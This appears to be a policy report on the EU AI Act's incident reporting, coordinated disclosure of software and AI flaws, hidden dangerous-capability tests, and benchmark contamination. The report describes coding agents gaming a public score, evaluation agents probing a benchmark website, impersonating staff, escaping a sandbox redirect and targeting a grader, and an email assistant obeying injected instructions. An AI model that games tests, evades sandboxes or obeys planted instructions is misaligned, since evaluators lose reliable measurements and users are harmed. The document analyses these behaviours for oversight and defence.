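Suppose that in 2028 Tallow discovers that SiftWell has been marking down applicants with foreign-sounding names. Article 73 would require the company to report this to the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. The report would not go into the register. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out the deadlines, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

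| Serious incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

Tallow would normally have 15 days to report. If SiftWell had harmed applicants as a group in at least two countries besides Belgium, the case could count as a widespread infringement, and Tallow would have two days. It could send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

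For violations of rights, the draft interprets the duty as covering only those that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, so one unfairly rejected nurse would probably not be enough. Near misses do not count. For AI medical devices, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights, presumably because medical device law already requires reports of physical harm. The draft's first example of indirect harm, a misread medical image, is therefore confusing, because software that reads such images will often be a medical device.

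Sources disagree about when the duty begins. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026, the date in the original Act. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), gives December 2027 and August 2028, the same dates as for the other high-risk duties. The later dates make more sense, for the same reason as with registration. The bank's page still lists the Commission's guidance as a draft.

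Several public bodies may see a report. If the provider also developed the general-purpose model inside its system, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office, which passes the relevant information to a national authority. Incidents involving the models themselves fall under separate rules. When an incident violates rights, Article 73 requires the market surveillance authority to inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality regulator. Since the Omnibus, those bodies can get documents they need through that authority.

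Article 73 does not require anyone to publish incident reports, summaries or even totals, and the draft guidance names only authorities as recipients of reports. The European Commission's announcement of the guidance, *AI Act* (2025), nevertheless lists public trust as one aim of reporting, and the guidance itself adds transparency.

The confidentiality rule in Article 78, which the Omnibus left unchanged, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, the conduct of investigations, and public and national security, among other interests. It is less absolute than California's exemption for frontier developers' reports because it protects certain kinds of information, not every report as a whole. A journalist could ask a national authority for the part of Tallow's report that reveals no secrets. The authority would answer under its own country's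 access laws, so the same request might succeed in one country and fail in another.

The AI Office must publish its decision, with the parties' names, when it finds that a company under its supervision has broken the Act or when it makes such a company's promises binding. An incident that leads to such a decision would become known, perhaps long afterwards, but an incident that the company fixed quickly might never become public.

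### Using a register without incident records

The register should be most useful after a failure has become public elsewhere. If a newspaper revealed SiftWell's bias, a reader could look up every public body that had registered its use and ask each one how it had responded. An entry in the AI Incident Database could link to the exact product, which press reports often don't identify. Because the register's public entries will be machine-readable, researchers could also count the hiring systems on sale or see which public bodies depend on the same supplier.

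An employer can't use the register to find out which system is safer. Its closest equivalent to an incident record is the status field, where a provider must record a recall. A second hospital could learn from that field to stop using SiftWell, but not whether the fault was bias, a security flaw or a wrong date format. The absence of a recall also wouldn't show that a product is reliable.

In Europe, only the authorities will be able to connect an AI system's register entry with its incident reports, whereas American researchers can link AI medical devices to their recalls. The European authorities could publish some of this information by adding two fields to the public entry: the date of any serious incident and a one-sentence finding once the investigation ends. For a system that hospitals use to rank applicants, the fields might read "March 2028: ranked applicants with foreign-sounding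 names lower; corrected in May." Other hospitals would then know what to check in their past decisions, and the entry would reveal nothing about how the system works.

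## Security flaws and dangerous test material

A register entry reporting that SiftWell had marked down applicants with foreign-sounding names would help those applicants without helping attackers. An entry about a security flaw helps the people at risk, but also anyone who wants to exploit it. The software industry has dealt with this conflict for decades, usually by publishing most flaws after a delay.

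### How a software flaw becomes public

The main public list of software flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each flaw has an identifier containing a year and a number. For example, CVE-2026-1731 is a flaw in BeyondTrust software. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the identifiers standardise tracking and repair. A hospital, its supplier and a government agency can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

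Many flaws reach the list through coordinated disclosure:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker.
2. The maker checks the report, and an authorised organisation reserves an identifier. That organisation may be the maker itself or a security firm.
3. The maker writes a fix and releases it.
4. The organisation publishes the identifier with a short description and the affected versions.

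Someone who finds a security flaw and reports it to the product's maker usually sets a deadline, and may publish the report after that date even if the flaw hasn't been fixed. The maker therefore can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring the report.

Defenders learn from the published entry which machines need the update and can check whether anyone has already broken in, but attackers also learn that machines without the update are open to them. After the BeyondTrust disclosure, Google's researchers saw one group exploit the flaw within four days and five more within seven, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. A customer that updated on the first day was probably safe, but one that waited for its monthly maintenance might not have been.

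Keeping the flaw secret would not have solved this. Google's researchers think attackers are using AI to compare a product's old and new versions, so the fix can reveal the flaw. If the maker says nothing, those attackers still learn about it, while customers have no reason to install the fix quickly. Before a fix exists, secrecy protects customers until somebody else finds the same flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder and the maker therefore keep the flaw secret until the maker has written a fix or the finder is no longer willing to wait.

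### What happens after publication

By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) also cites the tracking site CVE.ICU, which had counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In September, experts had projected 96,000 for the whole year. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

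Security teams cannot treat 100,000 flaws as equally urgent. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that, besides severity scores, they need to know which flaws attackers are using and which of their own machines are exposed. VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws with evidence of exploitation. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws to the list in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in those months.

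VulnCheck put the share of published flaws that attackers had exploited at about 1.4% in November, down from 2.7% in late 2023. The share fell because the number of published flaws grew faster than the number exploited. In the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45%. The current share is probably an underestimate, because attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw and many of the new ones are only weeks old.

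The evidence on speed is mixed:

| VulnCheck's measure | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days | 80 days |
| Share of exploited flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication | 28.9% | 23.4% |

Garrity concludes that attackers are getting faster, but his counts of flaws attacked within 31 days are similar, at about 200 for flaws published in the first half of 2026, 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The surge in new flaws might explain part of the shorter median. If a larger share of the flaws available to attackers is new, a larger share of the ones they choose will be new, even if they work no faster.

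Google's figures are more worrying. Google counted 141 flaws that became public and came under attack between January and August 2026, about two-thirds more per month than in 2025, when it counted 127 over the whole year. Its totals are much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two organisations presumably use different evidence of exploitation.

None of these figures shows how many attacks publication caused. In nearly a quarter of VulnCheck's cases, somebody was exploiting the flaw by the day it became public, so defenders probably learned from publication what attackers already knew. In other cases, attackers might have worked out the flaw from the fix. A proper test would compare published flaws with similar ones that makers fixed silently, but outsiders can't count the silent fixes.

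### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

AI can help attackers turn a published fix into an attack, and the remedy is to install updates faster. New guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends updating within as little as three days for the most dangerous flaws. AI can also help people find unknown flaws faster, which is a reason to shorten the time that flaws are kept secret before publication.

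If attackers have a fixed daily chance *p* of finding a flaw that a researcher has already reported to the system's maker, the chance that they find it within *d* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*. The rates below are invented.

| Daily chance | Found within 30 days | Found within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 9% |
| 1% | 26% | 60% |

Giving the maker 90 days does little harm at the lower rate, but at the higher rate attackers will probably find the flaw within that time, before customers have had any warning.

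Anthropic has shortened the disclosure deadlines it gives makers for this kind of reason. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts them from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest. The 30-day period is due to begin in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

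So far, attackers have not shown special interest in flaws that AI found. Garrity traced 1,061 such flaws and found evidence of exploitation for 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the share for all flaws. He thinks giving defenders better models will, for now, help them more than it helps attackers. His employer sells help deciding which flaws to fix first, so it has an interest in showing that most flaws can wait. His figures also leave out any flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

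### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Shorter deadlines work only if makers can meet them, and Anthropic's records suggest that many can't. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. It keeps a public ledger of these reports.

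On 2 November the ledger showed 217 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) set that number against 37,966 findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated the criticism in the trade press. But the 37,966 were candidates generated by a model, and outside reviewers had examined only 6,376 of them. They confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The share fixed depends heavily on which total we use:

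| Compared with | Total | 217 fixes as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates generated by the model | 37,966 | 0.6% |
| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 | 3.0% |
| Flaws marked as disclosed | 5,087 | 4.3% |

The last comparison is the fairest, since projects can only fix flaws they know about. By 30 November, Anthropic had confirmed fixes for 629 of the 5,087, or about 12%. VulnCheck had found only 15 new fixes between early September and 2 November, so a rise of 412 in the following four weeks is surprisingly fast. Projects may have worked through a backlog, or Anthropic may have confirmed older fixes that it had previously missed.

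*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and patches it quietly, the ledger won't include it. The ledger therefore can't show whether Glasswing as a whole is a failure, but it shows a large backlog among the projects that Anthropic contacted.

Some of those projects also have to deal with bad reports, which take up time volunteers could spend fixing real flaws. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, according to VulnCheck.

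A strict 30-day deadline would therefore make many flaws public before they are fixed. Anthropic may not apply its deadlines that strictly. Garrity found that by the middle of the year, more than 150 findings had passed the earlier deadline without Anthropic publishing them. Anthropic could reasonably give a volunteer project that is working on a fix more time than a large company that has ignored the report. But if exceptions become routine, nobody will feel pressure to meet the deadline.

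Despite these problems, the ledger is a useful model of partial publication. Outsiders could count the backlog and criticise Anthropic for it without learning how to exploit the unfixed flaws.

### Flaws in AI models

AI products contain ordinary software flaws too. Garrity lists 28 that attackers have exploited, in products such as model-building tools and software for running agents. The maker can usually fix such flaws with an update, and the CVE process suits them well.

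A weakness in a model's behaviour is harder to fix. Suppose an AI email assistant sometimes obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message. The developer retrains the model, and the share of attempts that succeed falls from 40% to 4%. An attacker who sends 50 independent messages still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96^50), so the developer can never declare the flaw gone and publish the method safely.

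Other developers' models may share a security flaw, because a trick that works on one model often works on another. Pustozerova and colleagues list whether a given weakness generalises as an open research problem. If it does, reporting it privately to one company is not enough. A developer that has released a model's weights also can't update the copies that other people have downloaded.

Several researchers have proposed shared reports for AI flaws, including a process modelled on CVE. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report form, legal protection for outside researchers who follow agreed rules, and a centre to send each report to every developer the flaw might affect. The centre would fill the largest gap in applying the CVE process to AI. The flaw database in H.R. 9333 could play a similar role, and would fit McGregor's advice that governments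 begin with security.

In 2024, MITRE, the American non-profit that created the CVE list, opened a website where organisations can report attacks and accidents involving AI. It shares protected, anonymised data with a community of participants. As in aviation, confidentiality may bring in more reports, but the public learns little from them, and a small business that uses an AI assistant may not belong to the community.

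Pustozerova and colleagues note that researchers have described many attacks on AI systems, but relatively few cases have been documented in real use. Attackers have mostly preferred easier methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. This suggests that openly published research has not yet helped many criminals. It offers little reassurance about agents, however, because an attacker gains more from fooling an assistant that can read files and send payments than from fooling one that only answers questions.

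Withholding everything would also hurt defenders. Research on attacks has made models more robust and tests more reliable, and a company can't easily test its own assistant against an attack it has never seen. A sensible public report would describe the weakness in general terms, name the affected models, and give the attack's success rate before and after retraining. The working examples could go to developers and approved researchers.

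### Test questions that could do harm

The same problem arises with tests that contain dangerous material. Governments and developers want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A realistic test needs questions that only specialists can answer, and a collection of such questions with correct answers might teach something dangerous. A separate reason for secrecy is that developers might fit their models to a published test.

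The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, published in 2024, contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It leaves out the most sensitive material and covers related knowledge instead. Anyone can inspect the questions, but a high score doesn't prove that a model could help with the dangerous work itself.

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, contains 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. The full set was not put online, but the results were published. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Readers can understand that comparison, and governments can act on it, without seeing the questions.

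But the reader has to trust that the questions are good. If the answer key were wrong in 50 places, the public would have no way to notice. Outsiders can still check a hidden test in several ways:

- Independent specialists can review the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish their opinion of the test's quality.
- A government institute or another approved evaluator can run the test again and publish its own score.
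- The creators can release harmless questions in the same format, so that readers can judge the difficulty and the marking.
- They can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test, a short code calculated from the whole file. If they later show the file to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has changed a question.

The fingerprint proves only that the file is the same, so it can't replace the specialists. At least some of the specialists should come from outside the company whose model is being tested.

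### Announcing a weakness without the method

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

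Anthropic had handled earlier results more openly. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

Publication also let outsiders check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts still have to check that the theorem states the right thing. The public cannot check the December findings in either way without a published method.

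The announcement was still useful because defenders can act without knowing the details. The companies say that the findings don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist future quantum computers. A bank can begin replacing its older cryptography without knowing which part is weak. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive US government networks, had urged a faster switch. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) argues that the ability to change algorithms quickly now matters more than faith in any one of them.

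A delay is also unusually valuable here. A software maker can fix a program with one update, but replacing an algorithm means changing every system that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to make their own switch over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Because the work is expensive, the faster schedule is some evidence that they take the findings seriously. An attacker who has already copied encrypted messages could also keep them and read them with a later method, and no update would protect those copies.

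Withholding the details caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed warnings that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. Two days later, the NSA called for an immediate speed-up because of private disclosures from AI companies, but on the same day it joined other agencies in denying any immediate and widespread threat. The price of bitcoin plunged. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, without the details, people online claimed that major encryption methods were badly compromised or completely broken.

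The NSA's warning came three days before the companies' explanation. Releasing them together would have prevented some of this confusion. The companies could also have been clearer about how severe the weaknesses are. Johnson notes that neither they nor the government has disclosed whether the weaknesses only undermine mathematical assumptions or break the algorithms completely. Independent cryptographers could examine the work in confidence and publish a severity rating, as specialists can for a hidden biology test.

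The companies also say they told the government "promptly", but outsiders can't judge this without the dates. The companies may fear that the dates would reveal how quickly their models found the weaknesses. If so, they could give the dates to an independent reviewer now and publish them after the switch.

A stronger objection to any announcement is that rivals who learn that a weakness exists also learn that the search is worth the effort. The companies answer that other laboratories are advancing too, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is persuasive if several groups are able to make the discoveries, and two companies did make them separately. It would be less persuasive for a weakness that only one laboratory could find.

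### Which parts of a record carry the risk

The most dangerous material to publish is whatever lets a stranger repeat the attack or learn the dangerous skill: working code, the exact text that defeats a model, or expert questions with their answers. Logs can be dangerous too if they contain passwords or reveal how a company's systems fit together. Dates, severity and the progress of a fix are usually much safer to publish.

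| Part of the record | Before a fix | After a fix | When no complete fix exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, severity and advice to users | Public if users can act on them | Public | Public |
| Name of the product or algorithm | Usually withheld | Public | Public if users can avoid it or add protection |
| Method, working examples or hazardous questions | Maker and necessary experts | Public after users have had time to update, if defenders need it | Affected developers and approved researchers |
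| Passwords and personal data in logs | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

The product's name is the hardest field to decide on. Knowing that a large program has some flaw may save little work for a person searching by hand, but to someone with a model that can search the whole program overnight, the name might be almost as useful as the method. Better AI is therefore a reason to reveal less before a fix and to publish sooner afterwards, when attackers can work out the flaw from the fix anyway.

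## Safety test sets, public and hidden

Organisations keep some tests secret because the questions are dangerous. They also hide harmless tests, because a public test tends to become a worse measure the longer it stays public. Test items or answers may end up in a model's training data, or the model may be able to access them during the test. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes a high score weak evidence of how the model will handle new questions.

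### How a public test loses value

Much contamination is accidental. Developers train models on text from across the web, which includes copies of popular tests. They can filter out exact copies, but paraphrases get through. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test questions lifted a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4.

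Developers can also tune a system to a test without training on it. Suppose a team builds 50 versions of a chatbot, tests each one on the same public questions and releases the version with the best score. None of the versions was trained on the answers, but the team has picked the one that happens to suit those questions.

An agent with a web browser can look up the answers during a test, even if its model was trained before the test was written. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of contamination. The agent's search may reveal only which benchmark a question comes from, it may supply some of the question's context, or it may turn up the question with its answer, which the agent then only has to copy.

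A rising score can also mean that the system has improved. Suppose a public safety test asks a chatbot how to read a partner's private messages, and the developer wants it to refuse:

| What happened to the chatbot | Public prompt | Same request, reworded | New prompt from the same template | A different kind of stalking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It memorised the test | Refuses | Often helps | Often helps | Often helps |
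| Its developer tuned it to the test's style | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Often helps |
| It improved | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

A hidden set written from the same template would catch the chatbot that memorised the test, but the tuned chatbot would pass. Angulo and colleagues make a broader version of this point. They argue that withholding a test only stops the questions themselves from entering the training data, and leaves four other routes open:

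- The model has read the material behind the questions. A hidden medical test built from published case reports has this problem from its first day.
- The model already knows an outcome that the question asks it to predict, such as which gene turned out to cause a disease.
- The questions are new but follow a familiar pattern. Some models do well on fresh word problems and then fail when somebody changes the names or numbers.
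- The model finds the answer during the test.

### Three ways to share test data

A collection of medical scans, a set of safety prompts and a library of driving scenarios divide their material differently:

| | MIDRC (scans) | AILuminate (prompts) | Safety Pool (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | MIDRC | MLCommons | The University of Warwick and Deepen AI, with contributors' own libraries |
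| Who may test | Anyone with the open scans; MIDRC itself with the withheld ones | Developers for practice; MLCommons for the official grade | Enrolled organisations, on their own systems |
| What others see | About 80% of the scans | A small sample of prompts, and reports on graded systems | Scenarios, partly in exchange for credits |
| Who pays | A US government institute, perhaps with developers' fees later | Largely the consortium's members | Contributors, with scenarios; public bodies also support it |

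The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) gathers de-identified scans from many institutions. An imaging institute within the US National Institutes of Health funds it, according to the Radiological Society of North America's page *Medical Imaging Data Resource Center (MIDRC)*.

*Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (2023) describes how the centre withholds about a fifth of the images. It uses stratified sampling, drawing from each group of patients separately so that both parts resemble the whole. If 1,000 scans include 100 from women over 75, a random fifth might contain only 12 of them. Sampling that group separately would guarantee about 20.

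A developer with a finished program asks MIDRC to test it on a particular clinical task and group of patients. MIDRC runs the program on withheld images in its own secure computing environment, then reports the results to the developer and the FDA. Its outline doesn't include a report to the public, so a hospital would have to rely on the developer or on the FDA's often sparse summary. MIDRC calls this testing "a route for sustainability", presumably because developers could pay for it.

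A hidden test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody leaks an image. A company that submits many versions of its program, and keeps the changes that raise its score, gradually fits the program to the hidden scans. MIDRC can draw a different subset for each test, but the subsets will overlap more as testing continues.

AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons, a consortium that includes AI companies and academics, has more than 24,000 test prompts in each language, half for practice and half for the official test. Several suppliers wrote the prompts before MLCommons split them, which should make the two halves similar. Other AI models evaluate the chatbot's answers against a written standard.

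Anyone can download a demonstration set containing a tenth of the practice prompts, and MLCommons supplies the rest on request. Developers can run these prompts themselves with an open-source judge. MLCommons' *Technical Users* also describes an online practice test that uses the private judge and about half of the full benchmark, chosen at random. Companies may use the results internally but may not publish them under the MLCommons name. For the official grade, MLCommons uses the complete hidden set.

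The rehearsal helps honest developers find weaknesses, but it is also the weakest point in the arrangement. If its prompts come from the official set, as the description suggests, a company could see about half of that set before the graded test, because its servers must receive each prompt to answer it and could store it. MLCommons could avoid this by using only rehearsal prompts that it will never use for grading.

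Safety Pool has no comparable hidden test set. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that contributors earn credits based on how valid and distinctive each scenario is. Companies therefore have some reason to contribute an unusual failure rather than another ordinary lane change. More than 500 organisations had enrolled by January 2023, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. They can keep scenarios in their own libraries, share them with partners or make them public (ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International). Safety Pool lists the World Economic Forum and a UK government centre for automated vehicles as supporters.

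Test scenarios are shared so that developers can practise on them. A car that has learned to brake for a ladder fallen from a lorry is safer when it meets one on the road. But once its developer has practised on that scenario, passing it doesn't show how the car will handle a fallen mattress. To test that, a regulator would need scenarios the developer had never seen.

### When a gap is more than chance

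The usual check for contamination is to compare a system's score on the public items with its score on hidden items of the same difficulty. The scores will differ somewhat by chance. If a system gets a share *p* of the items right, and each set contains *n* items, the standard error of the difference is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 items in each set and scores near 90%, this is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. About 95% of chance differences fall within two standard errors, so a gap under about 2.6 points may be due to chance.

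The sets have to be large to reveal a small gap. For scores near 90%:

| Items in each set | Standard error of the difference | Gap that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 6.6 points | 13 points |
| 200 | 3.0 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 12,000 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |

Scoring systems only on the hidden part of a test makes the scores less precise. If an organisation hides 200 of its 1,000 items and scores systems on those alone, the standard error of each score is about 2.2 times what it would be on the full test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the same relationship in a simulation of 13 benchmarks, in which smaller hidden sets made the scores noisier and developers took longer to learn how good their models were.

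The formula assumes that the items are independent. Fifty scans from one patient provide much less information than fifty scans from fifty patients. The formula also doesn't separate contamination from a difference in difficulty, since a model will do better on the public half if that half is easier.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a set of unreleased tasks matched to the public ones, but warns that even carefully matched sets can differ in difficulty. It cites a 2024 comparison in which some models scored up to 16 points higher on a public test than on a closely matched one.

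A better design is to measure the gap in scores between the public and hidden problems before releasing any. For *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) wrote 820 reasoning problems and tested 22 models on them, then released 615 and kept the rest hidden. None of those models could have trained on the problems, so any gap between the two parts came from chance or difficulty. If later models show a wider gap, the increase will be much better evidence than the gap itself that they were exposed to the public problems.

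### Recent measurements

The clearest recent gap between public and hidden scores comes from an experiment in *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) that invited cheating. Users pressed two coding agents, based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to keep raising a public score. Both found shortcuts in all ten runs. The public score reached 100% every time, while accuracy on hidden data averaged about 81%. GPT-5.4 typically took a shortcut in the first or second round, and Claude Opus 4.6 in the third or fourth. An agent can therefore reach a perfect public score without fully solving the task, though ten runs can't show how common this is in ordinary work.

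Competition results are harder to interpret. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) found that several entries with the top public planning score fell by 9 to 26 points on the hidden test. It attributes the drops to strategies that fitted the public feedback. But most of the scores it reports go up in steps of one-eleventh, so the public test probably had only 11 tasks. If the hidden test was about as small and entries got around 60% right, chance alone could explain a gap as large as 41 points.

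The top public scorers were also likely to fall because some had been lucky. One entry rose, from 45 to 64. The competition is stronger evidence against ranking systems on 11 tasks than for any particular explanation of why scores fall.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026) tested how well models use software tools on 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models did better on the public tasks, with gaps from −0.8 to 9.6 points. With sets of this size, chance could explain a gap of up to about 6.2 points for a model scoring 50%, and smaller gaps at other scores. OpenAI's models had gaps of 7.0 to 9.6 points, averaging 8.4, while the averages for Google, Anthropic and open-source models were between 3.8 and 5.2.

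If the public half is easier, that could explain a gap that all the models share, but it less easily explains why the gap is three or four points larger for OpenAI's models. However, models from one company tend to resemble each other and may fail the same private tasks for reasons unrelated to exposure to the public ones. The paper seems right to treat the pattern as a signal for further auditing rather than as proof of contamination.

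Other studies found no sign that models score higher on questions because they are public. In *CleanScore*, Opoku (2026) took 200 questions from each of two well-known tests, one of school arithmetic and one of science. He rewrote every question twice, keeping the facts and the answer, and used a private bank of questions to estimate how much rewriting alone changes a score. Five open models showed no advantage that looked like the result of having seen the questions before.

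The uncertainty was often large. In four of the ten combinations of model and test, the data ruled out an advantage much above five points, but in others an advantage of up to 21 points remained possible. The method also checks only whether a model does better with the familiar wording, so it would miss a model that had learned the underlying facts from the test and did well on both versions. Opoku warns against drawing strong conclusions from a negative result.

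*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested three agents on 41 public engineering cases and 41 newly generated ones. All three did at least as well on the new cases. Codex, for example, averaged 0.973 on the public cases and 0.995 on the new ones. The new cases may have been slightly easier, and the scores were so close to the maximum that a small advantage on the public cases would have been hard to detect.

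The largest well-supported gap therefore comes from agents repeatedly pushed to improve a score they could see. For ordinary models on ordinary tests, recent gaps are often too small, or the tests too short, to tell whether the cause is contamination, chance or a difference in difficulty. A safety regulator should worry most about a public test when a company's sales or permission to operate depend on the score, because the pressure to raise it is greatest then.

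Hiding a test doesn't keep it useful forever. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found that the top models had become hard to tell apart on 29 of them. Private benchmarks fared no better than public ones, but the sample included only four private ones, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Models can also score similarly near the top because they have all learned the skill being tested, which secrecy can't and shouldn't prevent.

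### Agents looking for answers on the web

In October 2026, during a safety evaluation run by the company Trajectory Labs, AI agents looked for benchmark answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in which the agents probed the site and impersonated staff. The agents got no private data.

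According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task, with answers that did not exist, and told them never to give up. When the company redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, they got back to the real one.

No score rose as a result, so this attempt at contamination failed. But an agent can cause trouble for the organisation whose website it searches even if it finds no real answers. Accounts differ on what the agents reached in the more serious Hugging Face breach of July. Angulo and colleagues note that OpenAI said in its first disclosure that the agents had obtained an answer key, while the independent investigation found that they had aimed at the program that marks the answers.

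Cutting off internet access and reading the agents' logs should prevent or detect most attempts to look up answers. These measures aren't enough if an agent can break out of the test environment, because it may also alter the logs. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to monitor the environment's boundary separately. They also point out that a benchmark's creator can't certify that no agent looked up the answers, because that depends on the particular run. Whoever reports the score therefore has to report the checks too.

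Epoch AI and Trajectory both published accounts of the October events, although no regulator required them to. Trajectory disclosed that oversight lapsed while a manager was on medical leave, a detail other evaluators can learn from. Epoch AI proposed that evaluators obtain consent before a test, monitor the agents during it and report fully afterwards.

### What outsiders can't check in a hidden test

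Wrong answers in the key are the simplest example of an error that outside researchers can find when they have a test's questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a popular public test, and found 63 wrong entries in the answer key, about 1.2% of the questions. That is enough to change the order of models whose scores are a point apart.

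OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. If a hidden safety test had the same share of broken tasks, a regulator might reject a good product or approve a bad one, and no outsider could explain why.

Missing groups are also hard to spot, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show that a set of scans contains hardly any from older women. The holder can fix much of this without releasing any images by publishing the number of patients and the accuracy for each group, though patient privacy may limit how small the groups can be.

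Favoured access is harder to fix because the people who hold the test may benefit from it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues discuss Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also ranks models on private tests. Its customers could gain an advantage from training data that resembles the test, even if Scale AI never shows them a question.

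Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, and published only the strongest result. Suppose the 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of one point. The best score would exceed the true one by about two points on average, through luck alone, while a company allowed only one attempt would get no such advantage.

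### Possible remedies

Truong and colleagues propose hiding the questions and answers but publishing what the test is meant to measure, how it was validated and why its scores deserve trust. NIST's long-running face recognition tests come close to this. The agency keeps the photographs secret, lets any company enter and publishes the error rates, including differences between demographic groups. NIST has no product to sell, which makes its secrecy easier to accept. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* similarly offers voluntary tests of AI models on withheld data.

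If a published sample is drawn at random from the hidden set, outsiders can use it to estimate how many of the test's questions are faulty. If they check 300 random items and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. The test's holder would then have to retire those items, since developers could train on them. AILuminate's demonstration prompts can't be used to estimate the official test's error rate because they come from the practice set.

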